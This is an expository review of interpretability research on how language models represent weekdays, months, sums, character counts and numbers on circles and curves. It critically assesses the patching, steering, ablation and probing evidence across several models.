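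Patching between the two kinds of question is more convincing. Swapping the layer-18 answer subspace from "6+8=" into any question about months should produce February, and such swaps succeeded about as often as the model answers ordinary month questions correctly. Swaps into questions about weekdays and hours also succeeded at least 40% of the time. In the other direction, a swap from "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model write 14. Swaps in this direction produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The extra 100 makes sense if the model represents numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. These periods all divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall at the same point on each circle.

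Two questions with the answer March can have different sums, 3 and 15, and patching activations from these questions into a plain addition problem produced different numbers. A month circle couldn't represent this difference because it has only one point for March. For questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching still produced the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to the right month, here June.

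Weekdays fit less neatly than months, perhaps because they have no agreed numbers. The patching results made the most sense with Monday as 5, while another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers call this messy and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days.

### Steering the sum

The researchers next used plain addition problems to fit probes for the sum's Fourier features, then used those probes to steer the model's calendar answers. For "four months after March", the sum is 4 + 3 = 7. They changed the angle on each circle to the one for 6, which is 216° on the circle of period 10, and expected June instead of July. On average over all the prompts, the model shifted toward the intended month.

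However, the researchers had to multiply each circle's radius by ten. Results for single prompts were also noisy. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". A general disturbance wouldn't favour the intended month, so the model must be able to use these directions. But a push this large takes the activation far outside its usual range, so the result is weak evidence of how much the model normally relies on them. The researchers suggest that these features may not fully override what later layers compute.

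### Removing 28 neurons

To find what computes the sum, the study looked for neurons in layer 18's MLP whose output falls largely in the answer subspace for plain addition, and found 28, about 0.2% of that MLP's neurons. They form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Nearly all the neurons that pass the same test for weekdays, months or hours are among these 28.

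On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a reading that depends mainly on the starting time by one that depends mainly on the gap. Adding two angles requires this kind of product, a step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate in GPT-J.

The ablation set the neurons' activity to zero. The calendar rows cover gaps of up to one full cycle, and all figures are percentages of correct answers:

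| Task | No ablation | 28 neurons zeroed | All others in the MLP zeroed | Signs of the 28 reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92 | 41 | 90 | 20 | 14 |
| Months | 81 | 37 | 78 | 15 | 8 |
| Hours | 93 | 51 | 81 | 16 | 4 |
| Addition | 95 | 24 | 86 | 3 | 0.5 |

Removing these 28 neurons did far more damage than removing the other 99.8% of the MLP's neurons. This is a much stricter test than comparing them with a random 28, and it makes general damage an unlikely explanation. Without the 28 neurons, the model still did much better than chance, so other layers probably contribute too. The neurons also matter in other phrasings. Zeroing them lowered accuracy from 95% to 50% when a prompt gave today's day and asked what day it would be in a few days.

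Two of the neurons respond to parity, with one active when the sum is odd and the other distinguishing even sums. Zeroing only these two moved probability from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity. For a sum of 7, for example, probability would move from July to June and August. This is the specific effect we would expect if the neurons represent parity.

### Two codes at two tokens

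The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different stages. Engels and colleagues changed the day or month at its own token, in the early layers, whereas the addition happens later, at the last token. Replacing June's point on the circle with August's passes August to the later layers, which then add 8 instead of 6. The answer would also change if the model added by rotating around a circle, so the intervention shows how the model represents the input but not how it adds.

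Engels and colleagues made a stronger claim, that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. Later evidence is against this for Llama 3.1 8B. But Engels and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* doesn't cover, so one of those models could still work differently from Llama 3.1 8B.

Some step must convert the month circle into the number code. Attention copies information with a linear map, which can only stretch, rotate or flatten a circle of twelve months, not turn it into circles of period 5 or 10. If Llama 3 8B adds in the same way, MLPs must make the conversion after the layer where the researchers inserted the new month. How the model gets from 14 back to February is also unknown, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* leaves it to future work.

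### Following the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) used the circle as a path for steering Llama 3.1 8B on similar questions. They took activations from layer 28 of 32, averaged those with the same correct answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the averages. They then steered from one day to another in 50 steps, either along this curve or in a straight line.

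The model's preferred answer changed in order along the curve, for example from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday and Thursday. On the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any one answer.

Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by adding up how far the output probabilities along it strayed from those the model gives without intervention. The curve scored 0.34 for weekdays and 0.36 for months, while the straight line scored 0.93 and 1.09. They also searched for paths of activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order. For weekdays, the fitted curve matched these paths with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for straight lines.

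Part of this result follows from how the researchers constructed the curve. It passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, and only a few layers remain after layer 28, so the model should answer Tuesday at the first point and Wednesday at the second. The researchers also ran the backward search within the subspace where they had fitted the curve, which makes some resemblance more likely.

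The jumps on the straight line are more surprising. On a flat circle whose angle encodes the day, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would still pass through the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday, but closer to the centre. If each day instead had its own direction, perpendicular to the others, the line would mix Monday and Thursday, with no component along Tuesday or Wednesday. The jumps therefore suggest that the days at layer 28 also differ in dimensions outside the plane of the circle.

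Paths other than the fitted curve also work. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learned paths at the same layer from the model's output probabilities, without averaging activations by answer. For weekdays and months, these paths kept the outputs closer to natural ones than the fitted curve did, but for letters and ages the outputs strayed further. Oozeer and colleagues don't claim that the model contains a true smooth manifold, because their data form a finite set of clusters.

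### Between Monday and Tuesday

A curve fitted through the days always has points between them, whether or not the model uses those points. Engels and colleagues found the first evidence that these points are meaningful. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation toward Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it toward Tuesday, as if the angle also encoded the time of day.

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." At layer 2, they moved the day token's activation around a fitted curve in equal steps and measured the response at the end of the sentence. The response changed little near each day and quickly between days.

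They also calculated how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. Earlier research had found that activations from ordinary inputs often lie in regions where small changes have little effect. A map of this sensitivity showed seven such regions, one centred on each day, extending inward and outward like spokes.

The size of the effect depends a lot on the direction. For movements along the curve, the model was 3.7 times as sensitive between days as at the days themselves, and Mistral 7B was 6.7 times as sensitive. With all directions combined, the ratios were only 1.12 and 1.30. In GPT-2 XL, the ratios were 1.34 along the curve and 1.01 overall, so the spokes barely exist in that model. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of an ordinary activation. The sensitivity map by itself is therefore moderate evidence for seven separate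 states.

Their test using times of day is stronger. They gave the model sentences such as "It was 7pm on Monday" for 22 hours of the day. If the circle encoded time evenly, the hours should have spread across most of the gap between neighbouring days, up to about 25° on either side of each day. The largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Early hours shifted toward the previous day and late ones toward the next, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekday circle.

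To test whether the small shift still mattered to the model, they took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day's activation up to halfway toward the next or previous day. On a continuous circle of time, halfway would be about 12 hours, but the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation equally far along the part of the late-minus-early difference that lies off the curve made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier in one direction and 1.1 hours later in the other. The model therefore represents time of day in a form that affects its answers, but not as a position between weekdays.

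Positions between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues tested sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became more equally likely, activations moved toward the centre and stayed close to the line from the centre to one day or the other. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. Neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly, so the evidence is clearest for days two or three apart.

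The last test checked whether any activations lie between the days, using 32,799 web excerpts that end in a weekday. The activations formed seven separate clusters once the researchers removed shifts caused by the earlier text. Before that, they seemed to fill the gaps, because their typical distance from their own day's average was 0.65 of the circle's radius and neighbouring averages were only 0.90 apart. To remove the shifts, the researchers replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This cancels any shift that is the same for all seven days but preserves any rotation around the centre, which moves each day in a different direction. The typical distance fell to 0.23, so most of the scatter came from the text shifting the whole circle.

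### Layer 2 and layer 28

Smooth steering and a staircase response can both occur in the same model because the experiments intervene at different layers. Suppose each layer moves an activation a tenth of the remaining distance toward the nearest day. A point 0.3 of the way from Monday to Tuesday ends up at 0.22 after three layers, but at 0.02 after 26. After an intervention at layer 28, few layers remain to move the activation toward a day, so changing it gradually changes the probabilities gradually, whereas an intervention at layer 2 leaves enough layers for the activation to settle near one day.

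Gupta and colleagues confirmed the difference using the same kind of question as Wurgaft and colleagues. Moving the starting day at layer 2 again produced stepwise changes, while moving the answer at layer 28 produced smooth ones.

This comparison changes the token as well as the layer. Steering the starting day at its own token gave the intended answer about 70% of the time through layer 14, but 0% by layer 22. Steering at the last token had no effect until layer 18 and reached 83% by layer 31. These layers match the account in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, in which the model moves information about the day out of the day's token before layer 18 and forms the answer at the last token. Wurgaft and colleagues were therefore steering a nearly finished answer. At that stage, a point between two days can mean that both are likely answers, so their result doesn't show that the model represents a time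 or a day in between.

The different claims about the circle now stand as follows:

| Claim | Standing | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| The days and months lie in calendar order around a circle | Well supported in several models | How much the dimensions outside the plane matter |
| The model reads the starting day or month from the circle | The circle is sufficient in early layers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B | Deleting only the circle, followed by a refit check |
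| Positions between weekdays have a meaning | Unlikely for time of day or doubt between days | The same tests on a concept that varies continuously, such as colour |
| The model adds by turning the circle | Contradicted in Llama 3.1 8B, most clearly for months | The same patching experiments in Mistral 7B |

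## Counting along a curved line

Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, stores the number of characters so far in a line of text along a curve. A straight axis might seem sufficient, since this count only grows until the line ends, whereas weekdays repeat. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes how the model builds the curve and uses it to determine where to end a line.

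### What a line break requires

Source code, old emails and scanned articles often have a fixed line width. To continue such text, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. But the model receives each token as its index in the vocabulary rather than as a string of letters, and the line width isn't given in the text.

One test prompt has lines of up to 50 characters, and its unfinished last line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters including its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so Haiku should predict a line break. The researchers also rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks at every width with high probability.

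Early attention heads estimate the character count at about four per token since the last line break, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head in the first layer covers a different stretch of the line and writes almost entirely along one direction. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93.

One layer later, a linear probe reaches 0.985. But a linear probe can fit well even when the points lie on a curve, as the parabola example showed, so the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis. If the averages lay on a straight line, one component would capture all the variation. It took six components to capture 95%, and in the first three the averages trace a twisting curve much like a helix.

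### Rotating one curve against another

At each line break, the model stores the width of the line on a similar curve. Attention heads compute how much room is left by comparing that width with the current count, which is stored at a different token. A head multiplies the current activation by one learned matrix to get a query, and each earlier activation by another to get a key. It takes most of its information from the positions whose keys have the largest dot products with the query.

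In some of Haiku's heads, these matrices rotate the count curve so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width. These heads therefore attend strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

A circle is enough to show why this takes more than one dimension. Put the count i at an angle of 2.4° × i and the width k at 2.4° × k, and let the head rotate the count forward by five steps, or 12°. The dot product is then

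cos(2.4° × (k − i − 5))

which is largest when five characters remain, whatever the width. On a straight axis, the head could only multiply the two values:

| Count | Width | Characters left | Product on a straight axis | Dot product on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50 | 5 | 2,250 | 1.00 |
| 95 | 100 | 5 | 9,500 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 100 | 40 | 6,000 | 0.10 |

The product is higher for a line with 40 characters left than for one of the lines with five left, so it can't signal that a line is nearly full.

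A single head's output is ambiguous because it rises and then falls as the line fills up. For example, one of Haiku's heads produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Haiku therefore uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset. Each head's output is nearly one-dimensional, but their sum is a two-dimensional curve on which each value has a distinct position.

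### Whether the next word fits

Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, which makes it easy to determine with a linear readout whether the word fits. In a simplified version with one coordinate for each quantity, the "aluminum" prompt gives (8, 10). The first coordinate minus the second is −2, and a negative value means that the word won't fit. If both quantities shared one direction, the activation would hold only their sum, 18. Ten characters remaining and an eight-character word would give the same sum, even though that word would fit.

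On real text, a flat boundary in three dimensions separated line breaks from other tokens with an AUROC of 0.91. Some errors arise because the researchers used the length of the true next word, which Haiku doesn't always predict.

### Resolution against dimensions

Keeping 150 counts apart on a straight axis is also difficult. Neighbouring counts have to differ by more than the noise in the activation. If each step has length 1, the last count is 149 units from the first, and this one quantity could dominate the residual stream. Normalisation would then undo much of the separation, because points on a straight line cover at most half a circle once a layer has rescaled them to equal length. At the other extreme, giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

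A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. For example, give the count n the angle a = 2.4° × n and the five coordinates

(1, √2 cos a, √2 sin a, √2 cos 2a, √2 sin 2a) / √5

As n goes from 1 to 150, the point goes once around one circle and twice around another, while the vector keeps a length of 1. Adding faster circles moves neighbouring counts further apart:

| Arrangement of 150 counts | Dimensions | Distance between neighbours |
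|---|---|---|
| Half circle, the most a rescaled line can cover | 2 | 0.02 |
| The two circles above | 5 | 0.06 |
| Ten circles | 21 | 0.25 |
| A separate direction for each count | 150 | 1.41 |

An error of 0.1 along the curve would shift the reading by almost five counts on the half circle, but by fewer than two on the five-dimensional curve. Unlike Haiku's curve, the example closes into a loop, but the trade-off is the same.

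The drawback is that distant counts are no longer unrelated. In the five-dimensional example, the cosine similarity between two counts depends on how far apart they are:

| Difference between the counts | 0 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The similarity drops below zero and then rises again, because five dimensions are too few for the ideal case, in which it would fall to zero and stay there. The researchers call this drop and rise "ringing", and found it in Haiku's average activations and in the probes they fitted. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, in which each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest.

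They describe such rippled curves as optimal. In their simplified model, keeping only the strongest waves gives the best approximation to the ideal similarities in a fixed number of dimensions. But Haiku was trained on a different objective, and the curves may have other causes. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace similar shapes to word statistics. For example, how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and they prove that this kind of symmetry produces circles and smooth curves in word vectors.

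If the similarity between points on a loop depends only on their distance apart, the principal components are waves. A helix in a plot of principal components is therefore weak evidence that a model computes with a helix, and Haiku's rotating attention heads are much better evidence.

Order alone doesn't seem to require a curve. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) reports that a tiny transformer, trained only to compare items, placed them along a straight line. That task requires knowing which item ranks higher, but not by exactly how much.

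### Ten features or one curve

Before they found the curve, the researchers tried to predict quantities with one-dimensional probes and made little progress, partly because they hadn't separated the current character count from the line width. They succeeded with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which learned ten features that responded to the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count grew.

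The ten features and the curve describe the same representation. For most counts, two features are active, such as one for the 40s and one for the 50s, and their relative strengths indicate a position between them. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks at the features. Autoencoders of different sizes learned features with similar ranges, so the division into ten isn't arbitrary.

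Researchers can use an algorithm to find the features without specifying what to look for, but they can only draw the curve once they know which quantity to average over. A rotation is much easier to describe on the curve than as dozens of interactions between features. Gaps between values are less of a problem here than for weekdays, because 150 counts sample the curve far more densely than seven days sample a circle.

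### Deleting and replacing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the count, the researchers set the top principal components of the 150 averages to zero at one early layer. This did a lot of damage only where the next token was a line break. Deleting a random subspace of the same dimension did not have this effect. The comparison between tokens is the more convincing control, because general damage would have affected the other tokens too.

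They also replaced the count in the "aluminum" prompt. At three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. They changed the last two tokens together, keeping the count at the earlier one six characters lower. Making this change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. A similar patch worked in the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining.

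Patching these subspaces is enough to change the decision, but as with the weekday circle, it doesn't test whether later layers use the shape of the curve.

The researchers also predicted a way to disrupt Haiku's output by changing the prompt rather than the model's activations. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in records of code changes, where it can mark a new starting point for the count. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted Haiku's prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tested had only a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away from the line break.

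### The curve in open models

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablation in Llama 3.1 8B, where three components capture 96.8% of the variation between the average activations. At a line width of 150, deleting these components at layer 5 made the model break lines an average of 22.5 characters too early, up from 7.6. Setting the components to their mean instead of zero had nearly the same effect, so the damage isn't explained by zero being an unnatural value. Deleting three random directions had no effect, but so few random directions are a weak control.

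Todd and colleagues also removed the three directions that their probes used to read the helix. Surprisingly, this had little effect at widths up to 150, probably because the directions a probe uses need not be the ones along which the activations vary most.

They then trained the model to make its activations match an ideal shape, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error over widths up to 300 changed as follows:

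| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| No training | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix in a random subspace | 10.6 |
| Evenly spaced line | 8.4 |
| The count itself, read by a linear probe | 7.9 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Correct line breaks | 4.6 |

The helix was the best of the shapes, but training the model until a fixed linear probe could read the right count from its activations gave about 90% of the helix's improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from a clearer count rather than the helix. Copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model lowered its error from 13.5 to just 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside those three dimensions.

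Predicting line breaks depends on more than model size. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found that GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7% of line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 63.8%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the curve made one turn in about 155 characters on text wrapped at 150 characters, whereas the circles of the number helix repeat every 2, 5 or 10. The curve may make one turn over whatever range the researchers measure.

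Models also use the mechanism for other tasks. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama 3.1 70B for sentences with an exact number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 responded more strongly as the sentence approached its target length. The same heads compared the lengths of random strings by aligning a curve for target length with a curve for current position. The similarities showed the same ringing as in Haiku. When Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model strings of 30 to 50 characters but patched in the closing marks of strings of 10 to 24, it usually predicted that the next string would end near the shorter length.

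### Ablation over the course of training

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026), Chaudhari trained a small transformer to break lines at a fixed width and ablated the count subspace at different stages of training. Early on, the ablation had no effect. The model then learned fairly abruptly to place line breaks accurately, just as a curve for the character count emerged. As the curve approached its final shape, the ablation did more and more damage and made the model less likely to predict a line break.

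The early result is partly expected, because a model that can't yet break lines has no such skill to lose. The growing damage is more informative, since it shows that the model came to depend on this subspace as it learned the task. But the curve and the skill emerged together, so the ablation can't separate the effect of the curved shape from the effect of having a readable count at all. Because the width was fixed, the model never had to compare the count with different widths, so it shouldn't have needed to rotate one curve against another. That need therefore can't be the only reason such curves form.

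### Brackets, tables and indentation

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They studied four tasks, one of which involved both the rows and columns of a table, and counted how many principal components captured 90% of the variation between the average activations:

| Quantity | Values | Components needed |
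|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 0–10 | 1 |
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 |
| Indentation of Python code | 0–5 | 2–3, but 1 in Qwen's middle layers |
| Table row | 0–14 | 1–4 |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 0–8 | 4–5 |

They conclude that brackets and columns form one-dimensional curves like Haiku's, while number size forms no coherent curve. The claim about brackets and columns is doubtful. If one component captures over 90% of the variation, the averages lie close to a straight line, whereas Haiku's curve needs six components to capture 95%. For brackets in Gemma 2 2B, even the line mostly separates depth 0 from the other depths, because the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction.

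Bassi and Tomar suggest that clean curves appear when the token alone determines the value. But a bracket's depth depends on the earlier text, since the same bracket can occur at any depth. Their probes for bracket depth were also only 53 to 57% accurate on new examples, compared with at least 99% on the training data.

For the ablation, Bassi and Tomar replaced an activation's coordinates along the top three components with those from a token that had a different value. In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered a probe's accuracy on indentation from 94.7% to 28.2%, while replacing the coordinates along three random directions changed it by 0.1 points. The drop is almost inevitable, because the averages differ most along the top three components and the patch inserts a wrong value there. As Bassi and Tomar acknowledge, the drop doesn't show whether the model's own output depends on these components. To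 test that, they would need to check whether the model indents the next line wrongly or closes the wrong number of brackets after the patch.

### Large counts that go wrong

Models often count a few items correctly but fail on longer lists. Bai and Mehrotra studied this in *Count Me If You Can*, using two models with about 30 billion parameters. Linear probes could still recover the count when the model answered wrongly, but the average activations for neighbouring counts were three to six times closer together for large counts than for small ones. A probe fitted to tell these counts apart can detect small differences that the model's output layer may miss.

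The probes don't seem to be just detecting the model's answers. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that, in seven models, probes recovered the true count in 85 to 96% of the cases where the model was wrong, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. Similar probes for the number the model wrote were right only 40 to 76% of the time. In models that take images as well as text, *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that a probe with a single output for the count did poorly in later layers, while probes with separate weights for each count still worked. A curved representation could produce this difference.

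Some evidence suggests that models do not preserve counts perfectly. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) fitted probes on lists that six models could count reliably, then applied them to longer ones. Beyond the models' limits, the probes recovered the exact count no more than 11% of the time at any layer, although readings from early layers still tended to rise with the length of the list. The models' representation of the count may become vague at these lengths. But if counts lie on a curve, a linear probe fitted to shorter lists need not stay accurate on longer ones, so the errors may come from the probe instead.

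Ablations suggest that late layers cause some of the errors. When Bai and Mehrotra suppressed certain late MLPs, accuracy on large counts improved by up to 20% and performance on small counts held steady. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found a more specific fault in five Llama and Qwen models that counted repeated words. An MLP about 90% of the way through each model replaced the correct count with a fixed wrong answer, and ablating it changed that answer. This shows that the MLP contributes to the error, but ablating it fixes the error only if the model then gives the correct count.

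## How task and conversation change the geometry

A direction fitted on one kind of prompt may not work on another. The activation at the token for 3 also holds information from the preceding text, so it differs between "I have a total of 3 apples" and "Example of prime value is 3". Whether a probe or ablation fitted on earlier prompts still works depends on how the new context moves the activations.

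### Four changes to four numbers

Suppose a model stores the numbers 1 to 4 with their size in the first coordinate and their parity in the second, −1 for odd and +1 for even. A probe fitted on these points calls a number even if its second coordinate is above 0, and an ablation sets that coordinate to 0. A new context could change the points in four ways:

- A shift adds the same vector to every point, here (5, 3).
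- A rotation turns all the points about the origin, here by a quarter turn, and may come with a change of overall scale.
- A linear map can also stretch or slant the arrangement, here by adding twice the second coordinate to the first.
- A bend moves the points so that no linear map, even combined with a shift, takes the old positions to the new ones.

| | Original | Shift | Rotation | Linear map | Bend |
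|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | (6, 2) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (7, 4) | (−1, 2) | (4, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (3, −1) | (8, 2) | (1, 3) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| 4 | (4, 1) | (9, 4) | (−1, 4) | (6, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Old probe correct | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| New linear probe separates odd from even after the ablation | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

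The shift preserves the direction but makes the threshold wrong, so the old probe classifies all four numbers as even. The ablation still removes the parity coordinate. The rotation moves parity to the first coordinate and size to the second, so the same ablation removes size and leaves parity intact. Doubling all distances would do less harm because the old direction would still be right, but an old steering vector would move a point only half as far relative to the distances between points.

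The linear map is the easiest change to miss, because the old probe still classifies every number correctly. But deleting the second coordinate doesn't remove parity. The first coordinate still holds −1, 4, 1 and 6, and a threshold of 2.5 separates the odd numbers from the even ones. So a probe can keep working even when the matching ablation fails to remove the information.

The bend puts the odd numbers on one diagonal and the even numbers on the other, so no linear probe can detect parity, even before the ablation. In the original arrangement, the points for 1 and 4 have the same vector sum as the points for 2 and 3. Shifts and linear maps preserve this equality, but the bend breaks it, changing the two sums to (0, 2) and (0, −2).

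### The numbers 1 to 9 in different tasks

*The Representational Geometry of Number* compares activations for the numbers 1 to 9 in prompts about quantity, comparison, arithmetic, order, parity and primality. The researchers wrote five sentences for each task and took the activation at the number's token, three quarters of the way through the model. They used BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 7B and a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on mathematics.

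To test for a common shape across tasks, the researchers averaged the activations for each number and applied Procrustes analysis. The method finds the shift, rotation and overall scale that bring one set of points closest to another, then adds up the squared distances that remain. This sum, called the disparity, averaged about 0.010 between tasks. It rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when the researchers shuffled the numbers, so that 3 in one task might be paired with 7 in another. They left parity and primality out of this comparison because those prompts gave distinct structures.

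The low disparity is good evidence that the numbers keep roughly the same distances from one another across the other tasks. This shared shape may have little to do with the tasks, because the residual stream starts from the same vector for a given number, such as "3", in every prompt. Any part of that vector that remains in later layers would produce a common shape. Comparing the activations with these starting vectors would show how much of the shape comes from later processing.

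The other measures come from the math version of Qwen2.5. Subspace overlap is the share of one task's variance that lies along the top principal components of another. It was below 0.2 for most pairs of tasks, but between 0.36 and 0.42 for "the number after" and "the number before". The researchers conclude that the model represents tasks in separate subspaces, which reduces interference between them.

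The overlap alone doesn't support that conclusion, because this analysis used individual activations instead of the average for each number. Suppose the numbers lie along the same line in two tasks, with a variance of 1, while differences between sentences add a variance of 4 in directions specific to each task. The overlap would be 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, although the number line hasn't moved.

Canonical correlation analysis tests whether linear maps can relate the activations from two tasks. It finds a weighted sum of coordinates for each task that makes the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats with new sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The researchers first reduced the activations to enough principal components to explain about 95% of the variance. The average correlation was typically between 0.80 and 0.90. It was lower for parity and primality, which the researchers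 interpreted as a sign that more complex tasks may bend the geometry.

A linear regression on the number's value gave the magnitude axis, and differences between class means gave the axes for parity and primality. The parity axis was 88.8 degrees from the magnitude axis, and the primality axis was 68.8 degrees from it.

### How much nine numbers can show

Nine points in thousands of dimensions are too few to test whether two arrangements are related by a linear map. In the four-number example, a linear map couldn't produce the bend because all the points lay in a plane. If the point for 4 had even a small third coordinate, a linear map with a shift could send the four points anywhere. The same is true of nine points unless they lie in fewer than eight dimensions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) shows more generally that a similarity measure unaffected by invertible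 linear maps gives the same score to every representation with at least as many dimensions as examples.

Procrustes analysis avoids this problem because it allows only rotations and changes of scale. Canonical correlation analysis is more prone to it. *High-Dimension, Low Sample Size Asymptotics of Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2016) points out that one can always construct perfect correlations when there are fewer examples than dimensions, and that overfitting is often a problem even when there are more.

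Reducing the activations to principal components lowers chance correlations, but they can still be high. Five sentences for each of nine numbers would give 45 activations per task. With n components from each task, two unrelated sets of this size have an average squared correlation of about n/44. For 22 components, the average is 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. The study gives a shuffled baseline only for the Procrustes disparity, so it's hard to say how far 0.80 to 0.90 is above chance.

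The angles also have a simple explanation. The odd numbers and the even numbers from 1 to 9 each average 5. If a model stored magnitude along a straight line and parity along a separate direction, the difference between the odd and even means would have no magnitude component, and the parity axis would be at 90 degrees to the magnitude axis. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are also usually within a degree or so of a right angle. Primes below 10 average 4.25 and composites 6.75, so the primality axis should tilt toward magnitude even if the model represents the two properties independently.

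The parity axis has a further problem, because the prompts name the class before the number, as in "The set of odd numbers includes three". A difference between odd and even numbers at the last token could come from the word "odd" in the prompt rather than from anything the model has learned about 3. The parity coordinate of the number helix is a different kind of evidence because it came from prompts that didn't mention parity.

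The researchers also didn't change any activations while a model was running. The results describe where the numbers lie but don't show that the model uses a separate subspace for each task or converts one arrangement into another.

The same team tested far more words in a later paper, *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026). They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in five others that drew attention to, for example, the words' sensory properties, and measured how far and in which direction each word's activation moved. In 23 models, the typical angle between a word's movement and the average movement was between 38 and 50 degrees. The angle would be zero if context shifted every word identically, and close to 90 degrees if the movements were unrelated. Context therefore seems to add a sizeable common shift and a further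 movement that depends on the word. No single direction accounts for the word-specific part, since the first principal component of the movements explained only 7 to 15% of their variance.

### A new order for the week

An explicit instruction can change the arrangement much more. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that the calendar had been redefined and gave the days in a scrambled order. For each day, they averaged the activation at the last token of the prompt over many questions, then compared the distances between days with distances on a ring. In Gemma 4 31B, the correlation was 0.87 for a ring in the new order and −0.03 for one in the ordinary order. When the prompt instead arranged the days in a tree of parents and children, the activations clustered by depth in the tree.

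At the weekday's token, the activations still kept the days in their usual order, and the new order appeared only towards the end of the prompt. Deleting the circle for the usual order could therefore have quite different effects at the weekday's token and at a token near the end.

David and Fomin also replaced the activation at one day's token with the activation for another day. Gemma then named the day after the new one, using the scrambled order if the prompt had stated one and the ordinary order otherwise. This worked in every case at the best layers, so the model uses the day's identity together with the stated order. But they replaced whole activations, so the result doesn't show that later layers use the ring. Among smaller models, Qwen 3.5 9B kept the ordinary order, and Llama 3.1 8B didn't form the scrambled one.

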